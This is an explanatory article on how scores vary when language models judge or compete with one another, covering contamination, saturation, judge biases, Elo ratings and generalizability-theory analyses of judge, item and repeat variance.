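# Sources of variance in evaluations where language models grade or compete against one another

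## How language models grade and compete against one another

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text, and an evaluation measures how well it does so. In most early evaluations, the evaluator gave the model questions with known answers and counted the correct replies. Many evaluations now have no answer key. Instead, a second language model grades the answers, several models set questions for one another, or two models play chess and the winner scores a point.

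When language models grade or compete against one another, repeating the evaluation usually changes the scores, even when the models are unchanged. The size of these changes determines how reliable a ranking is, since a two-point lead means little if a repeat could easily reverse it. An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation, and a *run* is one complete execution of the evaluation. A *rerun* repeats a run with nothing deliberately changed. A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models.

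### Why evaluators moved away from answer keys

An answer key only works for questions that have a right answer, and much of what people ask a chatbot for does not have one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a key can miss much of the difference between two models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 per cent and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, scored 52.1. When a judge marked their answers to open questions out of ten, LLaMA-13B got 2.61 and Vicuna-13B got 6.39.

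Test questions or answers can also end up in a model's training data, which is called *contamination*. Developers train models on text from the public internet, which can include published tests, so a model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding test, has 500 tasks taken from public software projects, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI did not estimate how much of the models' scores came from memory, but it stopped reporting results on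 the test.

The same audit reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but has since estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

Even a test with a sound answer key and no leaks loses its usefulness once the best models all do equally well on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define *saturation* as the state in which statistics can no longer separate the leading models and their scores are close to the highest the test seems to allow. They examined 60 tests, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that 29 of them showed high or very high saturation.

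"Nearly half" is a rough figure. The saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models' scores with the expected noise, and Akhtar and colleagues chose a noise formula that treats large tests as much smaller than they are. Under the ordinary formula, only 18.3 per cent of the tests stay in the same saturation category, although their order hardly changes (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which all the leading models do equally badly counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also found little benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of their 60 tests were private, so the evidence is weak either way.

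### Judges in place of keys

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench in 2023 for questions without a single right answer. It has 80 items, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, role-play and maths. Each item is a question with a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The evaluated model answers both in turn, and the judge, originally GPT-4, reads the conversation and marks each answer out of ten. The model's score is the average of its 160 marks. Giving a number to a single answer in this way is called *pointwise scoring*.

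The case for trusting a language model as a judge rests on comparisons with people. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of verdicts, while the experts agreed with one another on 81 per cent. With ties included, the figures drop to 66 and 63 per cent. GPT-4 therefore agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with one another, though the experts themselves disagreed a good deal. It was weak at grading maths. In a small test, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then gave it its own solution as a reference.

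In *pairwise comparison*, the judge instead sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every model with every other takes many judgments, since 20 models make 190 pairs, so evaluators usually compare each model with a single *baseline model*, whose stored answers are reused in every comparison.

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. For each instruction, a judge model receives both answers in random order and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. By construction, the baseline scores exactly 50 per cent against itself. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both baseline and judge.

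Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that length alone could change a model's win rate substantially. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50.0 to 22.9 per cent. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3 per cent. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then used it to predict the preference for answers of equal length. After this correction, asking for concise or detailed answers moved the win rate only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

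Arena-Hard applies the same idea to harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 questions that people had asked on the Chatbot Arena website. They had a language model rate the questions for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500. For each question, the judge writes its own answer, then compares the evaluated model's answer with the baseline's and picks one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It then repeats this with the two answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. The swap guards against *position bias*, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of the order in which the answers appear. Zheng and colleagues had tested GPT-4 for this bias on pairs of very similar answers, and it gave consistent verdicts in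 both orders only 65 per cent of the time.

The question sets of 2023 and 2024 are still in use, but the judges and baselines from those years are outdated. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and two versions of Arena-Hard with whatever judge the user chooses. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 items and two newer baselines, one for hard prompts and one for creative writing, and its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge. In the paper's own trial of small open models, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge throughout, Qwen3.5-9B had a win rate of 78 per cent against AlpacaEval's old GPT-4 Turbo baseline but only 50 per cent against the baselines of Arena-Hard 2.0. A baseline becomes less useful once most models nearly always beat it, because their win rates then cluster near 100 per cent. Lushtaku and colleagues also warn that these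 tests can be contaminated, because their questions are public and do not change.

### Models that examine one another and models that play

In *peer evaluation*, the evaluated models grade one another, with no outside judge. In the fullest form, they also write the questions. If ten models each write ten questions and all ten answer all 100, they produce 1,000 answers. The nine models that did not write an answer each grade it, so one round produces 9,000 grades. A model's score is some average of the grades its answers received. Adding an eleventh model adds ten questions and another grader. Systems differ in which models write questions, which models grade and whose grades count for more, but in all of them the measurement depends partly on the models being evaluated.

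Games need no judge, because the rules determine who won. Software called a harness connects each model to the game, passes on its moves and enforces the rules. Each round is one game, which ends in a win, a loss or, in games such as chess, a draw. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* introduced one such platform, Kaggle Game Arena, and cited memorised answers and scores close to 100 per cent on existing benchmarks as reasons for it. Google argues that a game gets harder as the opponents improve, so the test should remain difficult. However, a result measures only how a model did against those opponents.

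At the launch, eight models played a single-elimination chess exhibition, which takes seven matches to produce a winner. For the actual ranking, Google chose an all-play-all system with over a hundred matches between every pair, which would be more than 2,800 matches for eight models.

### Chatbot Arena, where people vote

Chatbot Arena uses pairwise comparisons like the designs above, but people do the judging. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, the visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which models they were. Because visitors write the questions, there is no fixed question set. According to its operator, the site grew out of a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026, and is still in use.

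Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes, but it also matters to evaluations where models do the grading, partly because researchers treat it as the target. Dubois and colleagues defended their length correction by showing that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, and Li and colleagues took their questions from the site. Researchers have also used its rating method in other evaluations.

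Human voters, like model judges, can show position bias. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded two biases in a new stream of votes, which came from ordinary chats that the site had turned into contests between models. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a correction for each bias to its ratings.

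### Variance, bias and standard error

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, opens with an example in which someone reruns a test of ten models the next day and finds that the top two have swapped places. Telling whether the swap matters takes a little statistics.

Suppose that a model wins 55 of 100 comparisons with a baseline. Another 100 comparisons of the same kind might give 51 wins, or 60. The *variance* of the win rate is the average squared distance of such results from their mean, and the *standard error* is the square root of that variance, roughly the typical size of a miss. For a win rate $p$ from $n$ independent comparisons without ties,

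$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

or five percentage points. A 95 per cent *confidence interval* runs about two standard errors either way, here from 45 to 65 per cent. Evaluators who compute intervals like this again and again will catch the true value about 95 times in 100, provided that nothing but chance is at work. This one includes 50 per cent, so 55 wins out of 100 do not establish that the model is better than the baseline. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, halving it takes four times as many. At a win rate of 55 per cent it takes about 380 comparisons before the interval clears 50.

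Li and colleagues used confidence intervals to measure how useful a test is. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, they counted the pairs whose intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6 per cent of the pairs and Arena-Hard 87.4 per cent. They obtained the intervals by resampling the judgments from a run, so the intervals reflect chance variation within the run but not the effect of anything that stayed the same throughout it, such as the choice of judge.

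*Bias* is error in the same direction every time. Suppose the model in the example is no better than the baseline but writes longer answers, and the judge's preference for length gives it five extra wins in every hundred comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to half a point and the interval runs from 54 to 56 per cent. This interval is ten times narrower than before, but it now excludes the true value of 50 per cent. Averaging over reruns reduces variance but not bias. Stanford AIMS Lab compares such bias to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

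Averaging removes only some of the variance. Rerunning the same 100 questions ten times smooths out luck in the answers and in the judge's verdicts, but not luck in the choice of questions, which may happen to suit one model. A thousand verdicts on 100 questions therefore give a less precise estimate than a thousand verdicts on 1,000 questions, and the formula above understates the uncertainty if someone plugs in $n = 1{,}000$ for the reruns.

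### From win rates to ratings

When many models play or face comparison with one another, a separate win rate for every pair becomes unwieldy. Evaluators convert the results into one number per model, most often on the scale that chess players use. An *Elo rating* measures playing strength in such a way that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

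$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which estimates all players' strengths at once from their pairwise results, uses the same curve as Elo in different units. Lushtaku and colleagues write the probability that model A beats model B as $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)})$, where $\beta$ is a model's strength, and multiply each strength by $400/\ln 10$ (about 174) to convert it to the Elo scale. Chatbot Arena switched from the game-by-game updating used in chess to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, and the ranking code that LMArena later published still fits that model.

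Turning the formula round gives the gap that belongs to a win rate:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 55 per cent corresponds to a gap of $400 \log_{10}(0.55/0.45)$, or about 35 points. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, the interval from 45 to 65 per cent corresponds to a gap anywhere from 33 points behind to 106 points ahead. A hundred games between two models in Google's tournament would leave the same uncertainty at the same win rate if none were drawn, but a ranking uses many more games because it pools each model's results against all its opponents.

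These conversions show that the top models on a leaderboard can be almost evenly matched. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena, had the top two text models at 1527 and 1520 in late November 2026. A seven-point lead amounts to winning 51 times in 100, and the summary treats the two as close to level. In a September edition, the top two models' ratings overlapped even after tens of thousands of votes, with the leader at 1507 ± 5 after 27,189 votes and the runner-up at 1505 ± 4 after 72,099.

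The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1500 therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scale, for example by setting one model's rating to 1000.

### What can change between two runs

Scores vary partly by chance. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer, or a different verdict, when it is repeated. Scores can also change because a company changes its model, and the people running the test may not notice. In 2023 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4 that it served to outside users, while Chatbot Arena kept counting all the votes under one name. The *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, gave the two versions separate ratings, 1201 for the older and 1152 for the newer. By the formula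 above, the older one should win 57 per cent of their contests. LMSYS said that a shift in its users or a lack of shared opponents might explain part of the gap. Judges that run on a company's servers can change in the same way, and companies also withdraw them. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which served as the judge for a multilingual version of Arena-Hard.

The table shows where each design's results can vary, whether by chance when the same evaluation is rerun or because an evaluator or a company changes something between runs.

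| What can change | Judge scores single answers (MT-Bench) | Judge compares answers with a baseline's (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard) | Models question and grade one another | Models play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Yes, if it answers afresh | Yes, but the baseline's stored answers stay the same | Yes, for every participant | Yes, and one different move alters the rest of the game |
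| The items | No, the 80 questions are fixed | Only with a new version of the test | Yes, if the models write new questions | Only if the evaluator changes the game or its starting positions |
| The judge | Marks can differ on a rerun, and a company can update or retire the model | Verdicts can differ in the same way, and AlpacaEval also draws the order of the answers at random | Grades can differ, and every new participant may add a judge | No judge |
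| The judge's instructions | Only if the evaluator edits them | Only if the evaluator edits them | Only if the evaluator edits them, and the same holds for the instructions for writing questions | None, though the instructions to the players can change |
| The opponents | None | One baseline, until the evaluator replaces it | The other participants, who also set and mark the exam | Every model in the tournament |
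| Chance in the game | None | None | None | Who moves first, and cards or dice where the game has them |
| The rating method | Average of the marks | Win rate, with or without a correction for length or style | Plain or weighted average of the grades | Points, Elo or Bradley-Terry |

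## Dividing the variance among models, questions, judges and repeats

A standard error combines all the sources of chance in a run, so you can't tell from it whether to add more questions, judges or repeats. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, separates these sources. It splits up the single error term that classical test theory, the older approach, adds to a student's true score. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the method in full in a 1972 book, mainly with students and examiners in mind.

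Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with an invented study in which every student writes on every essay topic and every rater marks every essay. The variance of a single mark splits into *variance components*, each for one factor or a combination of factors. Differences in students' ability account for 0.25, differences in topics' difficulty for 0.06, and differences in raters' strictness for 0.02. Another 0.15 arises because some students do better on one topic and some on another, and 0.04 because raters rank the students differently. The remaining 0.12 comes from everything else.

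An examiner who knows these numbers can predict how other designs would perform. If each student writes three essays and two raters mark each one, the error variance that affects the ranking of students is $0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09$. Real differences among students then make up 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 74 per cent, of the variance in average marks. Topics cause more error than raters here, so extra essays help more than extra raters. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, reports a similar result from a Californian science assessment, in which ten tasks with one rater gave more dependable marks than five tasks with three raters (0.80 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1), despite needing fewer marks per student. When language models do the judging, the judges can cause more error than the questions.

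### The parts of a score

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to tests that use a model as judge. The evaluated model takes the student's place, the items replace the essay topics and the judges replace the raters. Let $X_{mijr}$ be the score that judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to item $i$ on repeat $r$. Then

$$X_{mijr} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_j + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mj} + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{mij} + \nu_{r(mij)}.$$

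The term $\mu$ is the average score over everything, and each $\nu$ is an amount above or below it:

- $\nu_m$ is the model's quality, averaged over all items and judges. The evaluation exists to measure this.
- $\nu_i$ is how easy the item is for models in general.
- $\nu_j$ is how lenient the judge is in general.
- $\nu_{mi}$ is the model-by-item interaction. A model may be good at maths and poor at poetry, so it gains on some items and loses on others.
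- $\nu_{mj}$ is the *model-by-judge interaction*, the extent to which a judge favours this model beyond being lenient to everyone.
- $\nu_{ij}$ is the item-by-judge interaction. A judge might mark all code harshly and all letters gently, whoever wrote them.
- $\nu_{mij}$ is the three-way interaction, a judge's particular reaction to one model's answer to one item.
- $\nu_{r(mij)}$ is the residual, which changes when the same judge scores the same answer again.

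Leniency and favouritism are easy to confuse. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer MT-Bench and judge one another's answers. Gemini 3 Flash's marks averaged 1.4 points out of ten higher than GPT-5.2's, and most of that gap is leniency. But the gap was 1.7 points for Gemini's own answers and only 1.0 for GPT-5.2's, a difference known as the model-by-judge interaction. As a result, GPT-5.2 finished 0.47 points ahead of Gemini when GPT-5.2 was the judge, and 0.17 behind when Gemini was.

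A study with only one repeat cannot separate the three-way interaction from the residual, so Anand had each judge score each answer three times. Chance variation in the answers is harder to isolate. If a model answers each item only once, all the judges score the same answer, and the chance variation is counted in the model-by-item component.

### Why more items stop helping

Suppose that two models answer the same $n_i$ items, and the same $n_j$ judges score every answer $n_r$ times. Subtracting one model's average from the other's removes $\mu$, $\nu_i$, $\nu_j$ and $\nu_{ij}$, because they are the same for both. A hard item is hard for both models, and a strict judge is strict with both. The other four kinds of chance do not cancel. Each shrinks with the number of separate draws that go into its average, so the error variance of one model's score relative to the others is

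$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r},$$

where $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance of the residual. The *reliability coefficient* is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences among the models:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_\delta}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and testers conventionally ask for at least 0.8.

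The gap between two models contains error from both of them, so its variance is $2\sigma^2_\delta$. This gives the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest gap that an evaluation can tell from noise at 95 per cent confidence:

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}.$$

The measured gap between two equally good models will exceed this threshold in about one evaluation in twenty. Even when the true gap equals the threshold, the measured gap will exceed it in only about half of all evaluations.

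In the formula for $\sigma^2_\delta$, every term has $n_i$ underneath it except the model-by-judge term. With one judge and an unlimited supply of items, the other three terms vanish and the reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mj}}.$$

Adding more items cannot raise it further, because a judge that gives higher scores to one model's style will do so equally across all answers.

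This worked example uses a model variance of 0.10, a model-by-item component of 0.60, a model-by-judge component of 0.03, a three-way component of 0.40 and a residual of 0.20, with one repeat each. The model-by-judge component is by far the smallest source of error for a single verdict. The table adds the four terms in the order of the formula.

| Judges | Items | Verdicts per model | Error variance | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
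|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0060 + 0.0300 + 0.0040 + 0.0020 = 0.0420 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0006 + 0.0300 + 0.0004 + 0.0002 = 0.0312 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.0120 + 0.0150 + 0.0040 + 0.0020 = 0.0330 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.0060 + 0.0150 + 0.0020 + 0.0010 = 0.0240 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

With one judge, using ten times as many items raises the reliability from 0.70 to 0.76, just below the ceiling of 0.77 (0.10/0.13). Adding a second judge and halving the original number of items achieves almost the same reliability without any extra verdicts. Having the one judge score each of the 100 original answers ten times takes as many verdicts as using ten times as many items, but raises the reliability only from 0.70 to 0.71.

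Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges across items, so that each answer gets one verdict but every judge contributes equally. If five judges in the worked example take 20 items each, and each item has the same judge for every model, the model-by-judge term falls to 0.03/5 and the reliability rises to 0.85, still with 100 verdicts per model. In the MT-Bench trial, Zhu and colleagues drew samples with five verdicts per item. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51 per cent of samples with a single judge and in 20 per cent with rotation. The panel's ranking was the standard of correctness, so the trial shows only that rotation is a way to reproduce that ranking with fewer verdicts.

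### Anand's measurements

Anand estimated these components from 350,000 judgments. The competitors were 42 "systems" (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5 using one general set of instructions. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set of Anand's own. To build that set, Anand tested 71 questions on five systems and kept those on which the systems' scores differed most. The list of competitors was slightly different for this set.

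Six of the nine judges were current models, from two companies at three levels of capability. Anand added three others to test how much the choice of judges matters: a deliberately weak judge, an older model of the kind that published papers had used, and a copy of one of the six served through another provider. The choice matters a great deal. The table gives the highest reliability a single judge can reach with unlimited items.

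| Item set | Items scored | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges (95% interval) | Judges needed for 0.8 on 30 items, nine-judge panel | The same, six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 42 | 0.600 | 0.798 (0.68–0.87) | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32 | 0.706 | 0.829 (0.71–0.90) | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 17 | 0.792 | 0.918 (0.86–0.95) | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 30 | 0.746 | 0.929 (0.89–0.95) | 2 | 1 |

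None of the four sets reaches 0.8 with all nine judges, but three do with the six current judges. MT-Bench has the lowest value with either panel. Anand treats the six-judge results as the main ones because nobody would now use the other three judges. Anand also writes that a single current judge can never reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, but the estimate of 0.798 is too close to 0.8, and its interval too wide, to support that. The Arena-Hard estimate is based on only 17 items.

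The ceiling also depends on the judges' instructions. Anand replaced the general instructions with MT-Bench's, which use a ten-point scale and supply reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding, at no extra cost per verdict. The systems' share of the variance in a single score rose from 4.8 to 8.4 per cent. On matched systems, items and judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 on 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

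The theory predicts that the average of $k$ judges should have $1/k$ of the model-by-judge variance of one judge. Anand tested this by averaging random groups of two and three judges, and the observed variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted variance. Anand also worked out the best way to divide a fixed number of verdicts per system on MT-Bench among items, judges and repeats. The best division was 30 items and four judges for 120 verdicts, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080. A single repeat was best for every total.

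The ceiling also applies to human raters. Anand divided the rater-by-system variance by the variance among the systems on SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts and paid online workers had already rated. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for the online workers. This result covers only one quality of the summaries in one old task, and Anand concedes that it probably makes the model judges look better than they are.

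### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

All of these measurements used pointwise scoring. Anand also ran a smaller pairwise trial, in which four judges compared 12 systems' answers to 24 items with GPT-4o mini's answers. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order. After Anand removed incomplete results, 11 systems and 19 items remained. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.

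Anand concludes that asking which answer is better is much sounder than asking what score an answer deserves, and that the low ceiling comes from pointwise scoring rather than from model judges in general. The direction of this difference is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates from 10 to 87 per cent, and any reliability coefficient rises when the competitors are far apart. Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was between 0.954 and 0.974, and the lower end of its interval was 0.824. That lower end is above every pointwise ceiling from the nine-judge panel but not above those from the six current judges, three of which lie between 0.83 and 0.93.

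A test with a reliability near 1 may still be unable to separate similar models. The model-by-judge variance component in the pairwise trial was 0.0011, with win rates written as fractions. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference therefore cannot fall below $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011} \approx 0.092$, or 9.2 percentage points, however many items are used. Anand's estimate for the full 805 items of AlpacaEval is 9.8 points. By Anand's own figures, nearly all of this comes from having one judge, although Anand attributes it to the difficulty of detecting a small effect with a few hundred items. Adding a second judge lowers the estimate to 7.1 points.

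Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias. A system won 8.6 points more often when the judges saw its answer first than when they saw it second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant would not correct it.

### Published improvements and what papers disclose

Anand then compared these thresholds with the gains that researchers report. Five search queries produced a list of 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand drew 320 of them at random, and a language model extracted details from 312. Of these, 227 used a model judge to compare systems. From those 227 papers, Anand recovered 60 improvements on scales that convert to 0–5, 53 differences in win rate, and 44 results on scales that do not convert.

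The median improvement on the 0–5 scale was 0.28 points. Seventeen of the 60 improvements were on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17, and all 17 were below 0.54, the minimum detectable difference that Anand calculated for MT-Bench's 80 items and one judge. The median gain in win rate was 7.0 points. Of the 53 gains in win rate, 37 were below the minimum detectable difference for one judge, and 27 were below the one for two judges.

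The MT-Bench comparison is the firmest of these, because most of the other papers used tests that Anand had not measured. The 17 papers have not shown that another judge would agree with their improvements, but even this comparison does not show that the improvements were noise. The formula for the minimum detectable difference treats the two competitors as unrelated draws from a varied group. Papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself, and the two versions are likely to share many of the strengths and habits that judges react to. Those shared effects cancel, so the noise in the difference could be well below Anand's figure. One of Anand's own checks is consistent with this. On pairs of answer sets from the same system, the most common procedure reported a false difference only 2.5 per cent of the time, when 5 per cent would be acceptable.

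Few of the 227 papers included enough information for readers to work this out. About 91 per cent named the judge and 70 per cent stated the number of items, but only 64 per cent did both. About 46 per cent reported any uncertainty, and 20 per cent reported whether they had repeated the evaluation. Anand checked the automated coding by having a person read 30 papers without seeing its answers. The person and the automated coding agreed on repetition in 29 of the 30 papers. They agreed less well on whether a paper had specified the exact version of its judge (53 per cent by the automated count, 73 per cent by the human one).

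### Messing's total evaluation error

Five months before Anand's study, Messing (2026) divided the variance differently in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing calls the framework "total evaluation error", after a similar idea in survey research. It covers the items, the judges, the wording of the instructions, the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), repeats, and interactions between pairs of these factors.

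The main example is AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the work. Messing took 36 of its prompts and collected responses from four models. After three refusals were removed, 141 responses remained, and three judges marked each one safe or unsafe under several wordings of the instructions. Most responses were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed about a small group of borderline ones.

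Differences among the three judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average safety score, and differences among items within a hazard category for 20.8 per cent. The interaction between items and judges added 16.7 per cent and the interaction between wording and judges 12.4 per cent, while wording alone contributed less than half a per cent. Repeats of the same verdict varied a good deal, but these are shares of the variance of the average, and averaging over so many verdicts removes nearly all of that noise.

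Three judges are a very small sample for estimating how much judges differ. Messing repeated the analysis leaving out one judge at a time, and the three judge-related components together stayed between 68 and 83 per cent. So no single unusual judge produced the result, but three other judges might give quite different shares.

The usual confidence interval treats the judge and the wording as if they contributed nothing. For $N$ items, $M$ judges and $V$ wordings, the variance of an average score is closer to

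$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{judge}}}{NM} + \dots,$$

and more items do nothing to the second and third terms.

A confidence interval that ignores differences among judges and wordings becomes less reliable as the test grows, because it narrows around one judge's figure instead of the panel's. Messing found this in 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, which three judges scored under five wordings. At 2,000 matches, nominal 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one wording included the average of all 15 combinations only 78 per cent of the time. Messing's wider intervals included it at least 95 per cent of the time. They are too wide for this average because they also allow for judges and wordings that were not tested.

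Anand measured the same shortfall differently. Resampling only the items, the usual careful practice, gave margins of error for the gap between two systems that were too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Counting only the variation between reruns understates the uncertainty even more. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 computer tasks, reflect only variation between attempts at the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

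Messing then used the components in the same formula to predict the precision of 360 designs for the safety test that nobody had run. The baseline used one judge and one wording for all 141 responses. Using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the baseline and reduce the error by only a further 5 per cent. An evaluator with no extra money could reduce the error by 9 per cent by using fewer items and more judges.

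The advice to add judges does not apply to benchmarks such as MMLU, which is scored with an answer key. In Messing's analysis, questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance on MMLU, and adding more of them was the best use of the budget until none were left to add.

### Ranking models or estimating a score

Messing's 43.8 per cent and Anand's ceilings both describe disagreement among judges, but they cannot be compared directly because Messing and Anand define error differently. In generalizability theory, the *object of measurement* is whatever the scores should tell apart. For Anand, this is the evaluated system, whereas Messing's target is an average score, such as the proportion of responses that are safe.

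A judge that adds half a point to every score changes no ranking but raises every average by half a point. Anand's error variance leaves out this shift, while Messing counts it in full. Brennan calls error that excludes such shifts relative and error that includes them absolute. If judges in the worked example also varied in leniency with a variance of 0.20, one judge and 1,000 items would still give a relative error variance of 0.03, but the absolute error variance would be above 0.23.

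Messing's analysis has no separate term for the model-by-judge interaction, which sets Anand's ceiling, and Messing lists this as a limitation. Each "item" in the safety study is a prompt together with one model's response to it. If a judge favoured one of the four models, the effect would therefore appear in the item-by-judge interaction, mixed with differences in how that judge scores particular responses. Anand describes Messing's approach as taking the item as the object of measurement, which suits questions about annotation quality.

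Zhu and colleagues analysed one model at a time, so their estimates combine a judge's general leniency with any bias for or against that model. The choice of judge accounted for more than 94 per cent of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score when one judge marked one answer per item. Much of this variance would cancel out in a ranking where the same judge marks every model.

Whether relative or absolute error matters depends on the decision. Relative error is the one that matters for a leaderboard that uses the same judges and items for every model. A regulator or company that requires 95 per cent of responses to be safe needs to know the absolute error, because a lenient judge could pass a model that a strict one would fail.

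### What the numbers depend on

Variance components are averages over a chosen group of judges, models and items, and a different group gives different components. Brennan gives the example of essay grading, where one investigator may accept only college teachers as raters and another may want high-school teachers. Neither is wrong, but the reliability one finds may be of no use to the other. Between Anand's two panels, leaving out three judges raised the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.600 to 0.798. The choice of question wordings matters too. One of the five wordings Messing used for MMLU did not specify a letter as the answer, and many replies were cut off before they gave one. Messing excluded that wording, and differences in wording then accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. Including it would have raised the share to 70 per cent.

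The choice of models matters in the same way. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences among the competitors fell to 2.8 per cent of the variance on MT-Bench, but still made up 15.7 per cent on Arena-Hard. With one judge, two neighbours in the top ten came out in the wrong order 45 to 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anand's 42 competitors were combinations of a model and a prompt configuration, and on MT-Bench the configuration accounted for more than half the variance among them. If the aim is to separate the 14 models rather than the 42 combinations, the nine-judge ceiling drops from 0.600 to 0.404.

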